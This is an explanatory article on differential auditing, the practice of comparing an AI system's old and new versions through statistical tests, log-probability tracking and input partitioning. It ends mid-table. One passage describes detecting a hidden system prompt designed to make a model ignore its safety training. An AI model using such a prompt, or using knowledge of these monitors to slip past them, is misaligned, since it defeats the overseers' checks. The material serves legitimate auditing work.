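# Differential auditing: comparing the behaviour of two versions of an AI system

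## What is compared when an AI system changes

Differential auditing is a method for finding out how an AI system's behaviour changes from one version to the next. An auditor runs the old and new versions on the same inputs, sorts those inputs into classes, and asks where the outputs changed, by how much, and whether the change is acceptable. The method descends from differential testing, which engineers were using on compilers by the 1990s. It suits any AI system that is modified or replaced, such as a chatbot, a filter for abusive comments, or an agent that writes and runs code.

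Developers mostly judge an update by its average score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with known answers. The average can rise while particular answers get worse. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for an input that the old version handled correctly and the new version does not. The negative flip rate is the probability that the new version gets an input wrong, given that the old version got it right. In one of their examples, Qwen 2.5, a language model with openly available weights, correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and its successor Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey.

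### Policies and versions

A policy is the rule by which a system turns an input into an output. For most AI systems this rule is probabilistic, so a policy is defined exactly as a conditional distribution, where π(y | x) is the probability that the system produces output y when it receives input x. A program that always returns the same output for the same input is the special case in which one output has probability 1. For a chatbot, x is the conversation so far and y is the next reply; for an agent, x is a situation and y is an action. An audit compares the old version's policy, π_old, with the new version's, π_new, but the auditor usually sees only samples from these distributions, one per run.

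The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Researchers in that field also use "behaviour policy" for the policy that collects the data from which another policy learns. In an audit, a policy's behaviour is what it outputs, regardless of which policy collected the data it learned from.

A version is one fixed configuration of everything that shapes π: the weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt (the operator's instructions placed before every conversation), the tools the model can call, the filters that block or rewrite text, and sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. A change to any of these can produce a new policy.

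In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained for six weeks about falling quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the decline to three changes to the product around the model, whose weights had stayed the same. One was an instruction to be less verbose, which Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. Together with other prompt changes, it hurt the quality of the code, and the company withdrew it four days later. An auditor who looked only for new weights would have missed all three changes. The software that serves the model to users can also affect its behaviour. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently degraded responses from its Claude models between August and early September 2025.

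Customers of a hosted model may not know when they are using a new version. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that providers change weights, safety policies and serving software without changing the address at which customers call the model. They saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail a test for safe encoding the next, and suspected an unannounced change. With only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could explain the difference just as well, and they list it among the possible causes of drift. The best available label for a version of a hosted model is the model name with a date and time.

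The parts of a version also interact. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, found that a single GPT-3.5 update could improve results with one prompt and worsen them with another on the same task. A comparison of two sets of weights under one system prompt therefore may not hold under another. If several parts change together, the audit measures their combined effect, and the auditor has to swap one part at a time to find which is responsible.

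The auditor partly chooses what counts as the version and what counts as input. A user's message is clearly input, but a collection of documents that the system searches before answering could be either. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) treats the collection as part of the configuration, and calls for rerunning the same frozen tests after any change of model, prompt template or document ranking, and after major updates to the documents. A workable rule is to count whatever the auditor varies from test to test as input, and everything that stays constant as part of the version.

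### The old version as a reference

To test a program, an engineer needs a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Testers call this an oracle, and complicated software often lacks one. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described a way around this problem, developed through work on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. (A compiler translates source code into a program that a machine can run.) The test system generated random C programs, gave each one to several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler crashed, looped forever or gave a different result from the others, the tester had a "candidate" for a bug.

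A difference between two compilers was only a candidate bug, because the C standard leaves some constructs to the compiler's discretion, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. A crash is never correct, but a person had to judge most other differences. To reduce that work, the system first shrank each generated program, typically from 500 or 600 lines to a few that still showed the difference. McKeeman also counted command-line flags and configuration files as inputs, since they affect what a program does. The testers generated those at random too, and the first such test exposed a bug.

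The systems compared can be successive versions of the same product. When a company retires an old compiler, its customers still depend on the old behaviour, so McKeeman suggests flagging every result from the new compiler that differs from the old one's, whether or not the new result is correct.

In regression testing, the more familiar practice, engineers keep a suite of tests with recorded results and rerun it after each change to check that what used to work still does. McKeeman says that knowing a result has not changed is useless unless somebody knows that it was correct. Yet McKeeman also recommends adding tests whose recorded results nobody has verified, because if a result later changes, either the old version or the new one was wrong, and the developers at least get an alert.

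Differential testing of old versions against new ones has since become routine in large software companies. *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* (Gulzar, Zhu and Han, 2019) surveyed 117 engineers at Google and analysed the logs of 2,104 such tests. The engineers run a trusted "base" version and a modified "test" version on the same data, often sampled from production, so they do not have to write the expected outputs in advance. They check that behaviour meant to stay the same has done so, and that every remaining difference is expected or explainable. The drawbacks were long running times and noisy, unstable results. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) uses a language model to write tests that target the code a programmer has just changed, and was evaluated on 463 proposed changes.

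The old version of an AI system can serve as a reference in the same way. However, Google's engineers choose a base that they assume is free of bugs, and nobody can assume that of a language model. A difference between the two versions may therefore be a correction of an old mistake, and comparing their outputs will not reveal a mistake that both make.

### Where a learned model departs from a program

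A language model usually draws each word at random from a probability distribution, so a single version can answer the same question in two ways. Ma and colleagues note that this can happen even at temperature zero, where the model should always choose the most likely word. One pair of differing outputs is therefore weak evidence that two versions behave differently.

There is also no written specification for most inputs. The C standard settles many disputes about what a compiler may do, but no comparable document defines a good reply to an arbitrary message. Chishti and colleagues conclude that whoever deploys a hosted model has to write the requirements, because the provider does not.

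Further training alters an AI system's computation for practically every input, because it adjusts weights that are shared across them. A programmer who edits one function can often show that some inputs never reach it, but an auditor comparing two versions of an AI system cannot exempt any class of inputs beforehand.

In a conventional regression suite, one failed test points to a bug. With a learned model, individual answers change at every update, so Ma and colleagues argue that a test should cover a group of related inputs and fail only when the group's score changes by more than a set threshold.

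### The questions an audit has to answer

An audit has to establish whether the versions differ, where and how much they differ, and whether the change is acceptable. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

Two versions differ if there is any input x for which π_old and π_new assign different probabilities to the outputs. An auditor can test for this without an answer key or an opinion about quality, but needs repeated runs and a same-version comparison, in which one version is run against itself to measure how much difference chance alone produces. Suppose the old version answers a borderline question "yes" in 70% of runs and "no" in the rest. Two runs of that version disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the new version answers "yes" in 60% of runs and "no" in the rest, an old run and a new run disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. An auditor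 who measured only the 46% would badly overrate the change. A reliable difference on one input is enough to show that the versions differ, but even if they agree on thousands of inputs, they may still differ on untested ones.

To find where and how much the versions differ, the auditor must group inputs that the system can be expected to handle alike into input classes, and take enough samples from each. The auditor then estimates each class's difference rate, which is the probability that a judge (a person, a program or another model) finds the two versions' outputs different in the respect under test, given an input drawn from that class. If the judge can also tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, the auditor can compare accuracy class by class. The invented figures below, for an online shop's assistant, show why one overall number is not enough.

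| Input class | Inputs | Old version correct | New version correct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 500 | 450 (90%) | 450 (90%) | 0 |
| Refund amounts | 200 | 140 (70%) | 180 (90%) | +40 |
| Account security | 200 | 190 (95%) | 150 (75%) | −40 |
| Everything else | 100 | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 0 |
| All inputs | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 860 (86%) | 0 |

The average is unchanged because 40 more correct answers about refunds offset 40 fewer about account security. The average depends on the usage distribution, which is how often each kind of input occurs in real use. For a shop with 400 security questions and 300 about orders, the same two versions would score 87% and 83%. Individual results in the first row may also have changed, since the two versions may not have answered the same 450 questions correctly. As many as 50 questions could have gone from right to wrong while 50 others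 went from wrong to right.

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) found offsetting changes of this kind in real models by asking each of 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics ten times. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 38.6%, but 11.0% of the questions improved by more than Cacioli's threshold for noise, 10.3% deteriorated by more than it, and overall accuracy in physics fell. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points but fell in law. The Llama result is firmer because randomly shuffling the version labels could produce as many deteriorations as Cacioli counted for Qwen. All four models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A pilot of *Alteron* (2026), a tool that compares successive versions of text classifiers, similarly flagged 16 regressions over three updates. The largest number came after distillation, in which developers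 train a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

In the Claude Code episode, each of the three changes affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. Anthropic says the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, which its internal evaluations did not reproduce at first.

Whether a change is acceptable depends on the deployer's requirements and priorities, which a difference rate doesn't measure. Someone at the shop has to decide whether better refunds make up for worse security advice. Chishti and colleagues note that deployers who use a tool to detect drift must still work out which changes matter to the application, how much deviation is tolerable, and what to do beyond that limit. They propose writing the requirements as measurable rules for each category of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code,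 format all of its structured output correctly, and commit no security violations. They concede that they chose the thresholds in their own experiments by intuition.

The size of a difference between two versions' replies is a poor guide to whether it matters. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* recommends that testers look for breached constraints, such as new factual errors or weakened refusals, and ignore changes that affect only wording. Two replies can have hardly a sentence in common and serve the customer equally well, while a single changed digit in a refund amount can do harm. Sometimes a large difference is the purpose of the update. If developers trained the new version to refuse dangerous requests that the old one answered, a difference rate near zero for those requests would mean that the training had failed.

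## Confirming that the two versions differ at all

An audit begins by comparing each version with itself. The auditor sends each test prompt to the old version many times, splits the replies at random into two halves, and measures how far apart the halves are, using the same measure they will later use to compare the two versions. Repeating the split many times gives the range of values that chance alone produces. The auditor then does the same with the new version, which may be more or less variable than the old one.

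An audit needs both baselines. In the earlier example of a borderline question, two runs of the old version disagreed 42% of the time, and a run of the old version disagreed with a run of the new version 46% of the time. The new version answers "yes" in 60% of runs, so two of its runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. An auditor who used only the new version as a baseline would see less disagreement between the two versions (46%) than between runs of the new version (48%), and might wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

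The auditor also has to test both versions under the same conditions, ideally by alternating requests between them over the same hours, with the same settings and, where possible, on the same type of hardware. If the provider is about to withdraw the old version, the auditor must first collect enough of that version's replies for both the baseline and the later comparison.

### Why identical requests get different replies

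Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the model computes a score z, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software then draws token i with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the token with the highest logit takes all the probability.

Replies still vary at temperature zero because the logits themselves vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰, which gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The lab found that the computations in a language model's ordinary operation give identical results when repeated on identical data, which contradicts the common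 explanation that results vary because parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. The variation comes from the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Its size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects how the software splits up its sums. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server can be deterministic for any given batch and still process the same request differently in different batches.

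Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, and got 80 distinct replies. After the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding such routines to SGLang, a program for running open models. Auditors who run both versions themselves can therefore remove this source of variation, but customers of a hosted model cannot.

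Hardware can also change a model's outputs. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, using bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on a short set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a larger set of 500 problems it was about 1 point, and 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation on both. Runs diverge where two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. In a long chain of reasoning, one different token near the start can change everything after it. A drop of several points on a short benchmark may therefore be due only to running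 the new version on different machines.

### Testing whether the replies come from the same distribution

Let P and Q stand for the old and new versions' policies, π_old and π_new, and let w(x) be the share of the test that uses prompt x. The hypothesis of no change is

w(x) P(y | x) = w(x) Q(y | x) for every x and y.

A statistical test yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor reports a change when the p-value is below a chosen level α, often 0.05, which limits the rate of false alarms. The test's power is its probability of detecting a real change. Prompts outside the test have w(x) = 0, so the null hypothesis can be true even if the versions differ greatly on them.

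Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure the gap between P and Q with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a function k that scores the similarity of two replies to the same prompt. If y and y′ are independent replies from the old version and z and z′ from the new,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where E is the average over replies and prompts. The formula compares similarity between the versions with similarity inside each. For the borderline question, with k = 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, it gives 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.54 = 0.02. For two identical versions it would give zero.

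Long replies almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues let k count the positions at which two replies have the same token. This works with few samples but misses some differences. Suppose one version answers "left, left" or "right, right" equally often, and the other answers "left, right" or "right, left" equally often. Both words are equally common at each position in both versions, so the MMD is zero even though the two versions never give the same answer.

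To get a p-value, the auditor can pool the replies, shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times, and count how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the observed one. This permutation test serves as a same-version comparison without requiring new replies. It assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if nothing had changed, which is another reason to alternate requests between the two versions.

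Gao and colleagues first tried the method on known changes to five Llama and Mistral models, including quantisation, which stores weights with fewer digits to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the median power was 77.4%. The test could also detect that a Llama model had received a little extra training on computer code, although the prompts only asked it to continue Wikipedia passages. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial endpoints (an endpoint is the address of one model at one provider) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven served a model measurably different from Meta's published weights, and a few differed as much as an entirely different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

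An auditor who cares only about meaning can change the measure of similarity. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a second model to turn each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compare the similarities between the two sets of replies with those within the original set. If c of B shuffles give a result at least as extreme as the real one, their p-value is (1 + c)/(1 + B), which can never be zero. They suggest that an auditor who tests many prompts separately divide α by the number of tests. Without this correction, 100 tests at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms.

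Auditors who have the old version's weights can manage with a single reply per prompt from the new one. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, score a reply by looking up each of its tokens in the reference model's list of likely next tokens, taking the logarithm of its position, and averaging. They then rank the new version's reply among m replies from the reference. If s_i is the new reply's score on prompt i, its rank is

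r_i = (1/m) × (number of reference scores below s_i + U_i × number equal to s_i),

where U_i is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the versions are the same, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the new version chooses safer, more predictable words, they bunch near 0. With the n ranks sorted from lowest to highest as r_(1) to r_(n), the Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

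ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))².

With 100 prompts per test, this method usually detected 4-bit quantisation better than the MMD test, and it was consistently better at detecting a hidden system prompt designed to make a model ignore its safety training. None of the methods reliably detected 8-bit quantisation in two of the three models. Because this method needs a local reference copy, outsiders can use it only on models with open weights, but a developer who has kept the old version can always use it.

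Zhu and colleagues also compared each model with itself on two types of processor. At α = 0.05, about 5% of trials should have produced false alarms, but the rank test produced them in 6 to 9% and the MMD test in 8 to 14%. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the nominal error rate without first comparing a version with itself on the equipment used in the audit. Formatting differences can also mislead an auditor. One host left out the space at the start of every reply, and the MMD test flagged a change in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, the test flagged a change in 21% of trials.

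### Reading probabilities instead of text

If one version answers "yes" to a prompt 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, an auditor needs about 350 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Some providers also return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities for "yes" would be −0.36 and −0.51, and a single request to each version could reveal this difference if numerical noise were small enough.

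Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use this information in five steps:

1. Send the same short prompt N times to each version. Request one token of output, with the log-probabilities of the top candidates.
2. List every token that appears in any reply. Where a reply lacks one of them, fill in the lowest log-probability in that reply, since the missing value cannot be higher.
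3. For each token i, average its log-probability over the N replies from each version, giving a_i(old) and a_i(new).
4. Compute S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i(old) − a_i(new)|, where n is the number of tokens on the list.
5. Pool the 2N replies, split them at random into two groups of N, and compute S again. The p-value is the share of many such splits in which S is at least as large as in the real comparison.

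In the yes-or-no example, the gaps are 0.15 for "yes" and 0.29 for "no", so S is 0.22. The choice of prompt makes little difference, and the researchers settled on the single letter "x" because longer prompts improved detection only slightly.

To measure sensitivity, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark with 58 slightly altered variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made some variants by fine-tuning the model (training it further) for 1 to 512 steps, either adjusting all the weights or using LoRA, which uses less computation by training a small add-on. They made others by removing a fraction of the weights or adding random noise to them. They compared each variant with its original 1,000 times, and each original with itself 1,000 times. They summarised the results as an AUC, the probability that a comparison with a variant scores higher than a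 same-version comparison. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | What it reads | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token's log-probabilities, one prompt | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra benchmark | Answers to 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

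The costs assume the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it costs less than a thousandth as much. The methods also differ more in sensitivity as the changes get smaller. Log-probability tracking reached an AUC of 0.9 with about one weight in a thousand missing, while the algebra questions needed one in sixteen missing and Model Equality Testing needed half. All three struggled with LoRA, which alters the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

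The low cost allowed Chauvin and colleagues to check 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At α = 0.05, hourly tests would produce about 438 false alarms per endpoint per year, so they instead compared each day's 24 readings with the previous 24, and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. Nobody confirmed any of these changes. Two of the companies they contacted said they couldn't share details, and two did not answer.

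Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. Providers can also obstruct the method. In September 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models began rejecting OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 output tokens.

### Detecting a change without log-probabilities

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the reply. It looks for "border inputs", prompts on which two or more tokens tie for most likely. If two tokens have equal logits, each appears half the time. Suppose a change to the model raises one logit by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises only to 50.25%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to more than 99.99%. The researchers prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect on prompts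 where one token is clearly the most likely, and extremely easy to detect on nearly any border input.

Exact ties should never happen with perfectly precise numbers, but rounding and batching noise make them common. To find border inputs, the auditor sends short random prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The auditor then records 50 replies to each of five of these inputs, and later checks each input with three new requests.

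A token that appears in only one of the two sets of replies suggests a change, but it can also appear by chance. With three requests, an unchanged model with two equally likely tokens gives the same one every time in a quarter of cases. The researchers therefore measure how much the token frequencies have shifted and average this over the five prompts. On an expanded TinyChange with nine models, this method had an AUC of 0.90 at $2.20 a year for hourly checks, and still 0.87 after one step of fine-tuning. The best other text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88.

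Border inputs were found on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, in some cases only by paying for extra reasoning tokens. Of 53 endpoints checked daily for 23 days, eight showed lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. The method can therefore catch a real substitution, although replacing a whole model is a far larger change than one step of fine-tuning.

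### What a detected difference means

Retraining a model changes its outputs for practically every input, so a test of whether P equals Q should find a difference. The test still helps check the audit's set-up. If it finds no difference after a substantial retraining, both sets of requests may have reached the same model by mistake. Repeating the test during a long audit can also reveal that a provider has replaced the model partway through.

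For customers of a hosted model, log-probability tracking is mainly useful as an alarm. It cannot identify what has changed, or even whether the cause is a new model or a new processor. Auditors can save money by rerunning the more expensive tests of the application only after an alarm.

The size of a measured difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Across pairs of Llama endpoints, Gao and colleagues found that the MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the gap between the two endpoints' scores on a set of programming problems. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost equal scores because both endpoints failed nearly every problem, in different ways. One step of fine-tuning on ordinary conversations can produce a difference that the test detects but that harms no user. Determining whether a difference is larger than the deployer can tolerate requires a separate test with a stated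 tolerance.

A negative result is also limited, because a test can miss a real difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models, and cautions that a pass covers only the samples tested and doesn't certify that the service is faithful. Suppose a new version misbehaves on one request in a thousand and is otherwise unchanged. A test with 250 requests drawn from real use has a 78% chance of including none of the affected ones. If the misbehaviour depends on a phrase that appears in none of the test prompts, repeating those prompts will never expose it.

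## Dividing the inputs into classes

Once an auditor knows that two versions differ, the way they group inputs into classes largely determines whether they can find where. The audit will miss any change in how the system handles a kind of input that no class contains. Changes can also cancel out if one class mixes inputs that the update affects in opposite ways, as happened in the overall average for the online shop's assistant.

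### The category-partition method

In equivalence partitioning, software testers divide a program's possible inputs into classes whose members are interchangeable for testing, and try one or a few from each. *The Category-Partition Method for Specifying and Generating Functional Tests* (Ostrand and Balcer, 1988) distinguishes two reasons for doing this. A tester looking for errors assumes that any member of a class will expose an error as well as any other, while one who wants confidence in the program assumes that if it handles one member correctly, it will handle the rest correctly too. Both assume that the program treats all members of a class the same way, which a learned model may not do.

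Testers had partitioned inputs since the earliest days of computing, but without a systematic way to choose the classes. The category-partition method supplies one:

1. Read the specification and list the factors that affect the program's behaviour. (Ostrand and Balcer call them categories.) A factor can describe the input or the state of the system when the input arrives.
2. Divide each factor into choices, which are sets of values that the program should treat alike. Include some that nobody expects to occur.
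3. Write down which choices cannot occur together.
4. Have a program generate every remaining combination. Check the list for impossible, missing or superfluous tests, and revise the rules if necessary.
5. Turn each combination into a test by picking a specific value for each choice.

Ostrand and Balcer demonstrate the method on "find", a command that prints every line of a file containing a given pattern. They list seven factors, such as the pattern's length and whether the file exists, with two to four choices each. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 1,944 combinations. Ruling out contradictory combinations, such as an empty pattern that contains several blanks, leaves 678. Four of the choices cause an error whatever the other factors are, so one test of each is enough, which leaves 125. The tester then picks three unusual or redundant choices to test only once, which leaves 40. Removing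 the contradictions is a matter of logic, but the final cut is a judgement about how much testing the project has the resources to do.

The method produced 1,022 tests for part of a programming environment with about 35,000 program statements, and these tests exposed 39 bugs. An independent group then reported 61 more problems, 19 of which were faults in the program, so even a careful partition had missed some faults. The developers also saved a transcript of the last full run so that they could compare it mechanically with the output of future releases.

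### A partition for a chat assistant

For the shop's assistant, an auditor might start with these four factors:

| Factor | Choices | Rule for assigning an input |
|---|---|---|
| Type of request | Account security; refund; order status; everything else | Take the first that applies, in this order |
| Stakes | High; low | High if a wrong reply could cost the customer over $50 or expose the account |
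| Language | English; Spanish; any other, including mixtures | Use the customer's latest message |
| Length of conversation | Up to five customer messages; more than five | Count the latest message too |

There are 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 48 combinations. If the auditor decides that account security always has high stakes and order status always has low stakes, that rules out 12 and leaves 36. If few customers write in languages other than English and Spanish, the auditor can ignore conversation length for those customers, which leaves 30. Splitting "everything else" only by stakes reduces the total to 22 classes.

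Each reduction in the number of classes makes some changes harder to detect. If the new version gets worse only in long Polish conversations about refunds, and those conversations share a class with short French ones, the change may be too diluted to notice. When there are many more factors, testers often use covering arrays, which are small sets of combinations that include every pair of choices at least once.

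The "everything else" choice ensures that every request has a class, even when a customer asks the shop's assistant for a lasagne recipe. The order of the request types prevents overlap, so a customer who reports a hacked account and wants a refund counts under account security. If a large share of real traffic falls under "everything else", or many of the differences turn up there, the auditor should read a sample and give any recurring type of request its own class.

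The rules for assigning inputs to classes should depend only on the input. If an auditor sorted conversations by the assistant's reply, the same message could fall into different classes for the old and new versions. The auditor should also fix the rules before looking at the results. With enough possible groupings, some will show a decline by chance, so an auditor who defines a class after seeing the results needs fresh inputs to confirm the decline.

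### Evidence that changes concentrate in certain classes

Ma and colleagues studied this with five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, which were released between March 2022 and September 2023 and are now obsolete. They treated each of the ten possible pairs as an update. They used four prompts to ask every model to label texts as toxic or non-toxic. The texts were 1,000 comments from news websites and 174 discussions from GitHub, where programmers share code.

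Accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset, and 10.9% of individual predictions went from right to wrong. These negative flips occurred even in 87.9% of the combinations where accuracy did not fall. If developers treated each text as a regression test, about a tenth of the tests would fail at every update, which is too many to investigate. But developers cannot work out what to fix from the overall score alone. Ma and colleagues therefore advise testing groups of related inputs, as mentioned earlier.

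An overall score can rise even when accuracy falls on one class of inputs. In the update from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, average accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points on the website comments but fell by 16.8 on the GitHub discussions. An auditor who pooled all 1,174 texts would have reported an improvement of about 7.6 points.

Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub discussions but 90% of the negative flips. Because there were only two labels, each of these flips on a toxic discussion means that the newer model passed a discussion the older one had flagged. An earlier research team had annotated the toxic discussions, which allowed a finer breakdown. Discussions that attacked someone's code made up 21.6% of the toxic discussions but 33.3% of the negative flips among them. Politically triggered and severe toxicity were also over-represented among these flips. These finer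 results are less certain because only 16 discussions attacked code, and the same 16 recur in all 40 combinations of update and prompt.

Updates can change answers that a model gives consistently, so an auditor who tested only borderline inputs would probably miss many of the negative flips. Ma and colleagues put each question to the models 20 times at a temperature of 0.7. The models were less consistent on texts whose labels flipped, but 63.8% of the negative flips occurred where all 20 answers agreed. Twenty identical answers don't prove that a model is certain, since a model that gives an answer 95% of the time will repeat it 20 times in a row in about 36% of trials.

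### Where classes can come from

Testers traditionally derive the classes from the written specification. For each requirement, they define a class of inputs it applies to and a neighbouring class it doesn't apply to. If the shop's assistant must never reveal another customer's address, one class would contain requests for other people's addresses and another would contain customers' requests for their own. Ostrand and Balcer found that building classes this way often exposes ambiguous, contradictory or missing requirements before testing begins. A specification does not help with situations its writers never considered, which for a general chatbot include most of what users type.

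Auditors can also base classes on the purpose of the update. If developers trained a new version to stop refusing harmless medical questions, the auditor needs one class of those questions and another of dangerous questions that resemble them. These classes show whether the update worked and whether it went too far, but they miss side effects elsewhere. When Anthropic told Claude Code to be less verbose, the quality of its code fell, and classes built around long-winded answers might not have revealed that.

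Metadata is information stored with an input, such as its date, its language, the customer's country or labels that annotators have added. Dividing inputs by metadata takes little work and gives the same classes in every audit. However, as Ma and colleagues note, many datasets lack useful metadata. Metadata also can't separate inputs by a property that nobody recorded. For example, a shop may record each customer's country but not whether the customer was angry.

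Finally, a clustering algorithm can group inputs automatically. Typically, it represents each text's meaning as numbers, as Rauba and colleagues do with replies, and groups texts whose numbers are close. This can reveal kinds of request that nobody had thought to list. It works poorly for rare requests, which may be too few to form a cluster, and it cannot find kinds that are absent from the data. It may also group similarly worded texts that need opposite answers. "Is 17077 a prime number?" and "Is 17078 a prime number?" would probably land in the same cluster, but only 17077 is prime.

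An auditor can combine all four sources by first defining classes from the specification and the purpose of the update, then splitting those classes by metadata, and using clusters to look for patterns in "everything else".

### Learning classes from the old version's results

*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for classes that meet two requirements. The inputs in a class should be similar enough for a few to represent the rest, and the old version should either succeed on nearly all the inputs or fail on nearly all of them.

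CASPER was tested on an agent that repairs software, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported problems from 12 Python projects. After the old version of the agent has attempted every problem, CASPER calculates ten measures from the log of each attempt, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how often the agent edited the same file. Two problems therefore count as similar if the agent worked on them in similar ways, even if their descriptions have little in common.

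An evolutionary search then looks for a good partition. Each candidate is a list that gives every problem a class number, and the search starts with random candidates. It scores them on how close together the problems in each class are, how far apart the classes are, and how consistent the old version's results are. The consistency of class S is

consistency(S) = (number of problems in S with the more common result) / (number of problems in S),

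so a class in which the agent solved nine problems out of ten scores 0.9. The search favours candidates that no other candidate beats on every measure. It creates new ones by swapping class numbers between pairs of candidates and moving a few problems at random. After several thousand rounds, it picks a compromise for which a small gain on one measure would cost a lot on another.

CASPER produced 52 or 60 classes of 5 to 19 problems, depending on the old version. Their average consistency was 97% to 98%, compared with 74% to 84% for two standard clustering algorithms. Problems within a class were more similar with CASPER than with either algorithm for two of the three old versions, but one of the algorithms did better for the third. The other algorithm, HDBSCAN, discards inputs that fit no cluster. It placed only 333 to 389 of the 500 problems, so an auditor who used it would have to put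 the rest in "everything else".

Muse and colleagues measured consistency on the same results that the search had used to form the classes, so the high scores do not show that the old version would perform as consistently on new problems. A new problem can't be assigned to a class until the old version has attempted it, and one of the ten measures also requires the correct repair.

After an update, CASPER ranks the classes so that developers can first examine those most likely to have got worse. The new version attempts one to four problems from each class. A classifier trained on other updates then uses the change in the failure rate and the share of the class that was tested to predict whether the class got worse, improved or stayed the same. CASPER lists the classes predicted to have got worse first, and orders the classes within each predicted group by how much the agent's behaviour shifted,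 starting with the largest shift.

The researchers scored each ranking by calculating the share of truly worse classes that a developer would have found at each point down the list, then taking the area under that curve. Half the classes in each set had got worse, so a perfect ranking would score about 0.75.

| Update | Problems solved | Classes that got worse | Random order | CASPER, one problem per class | CASPER, four per class |
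|---|---|---|---|---|---|
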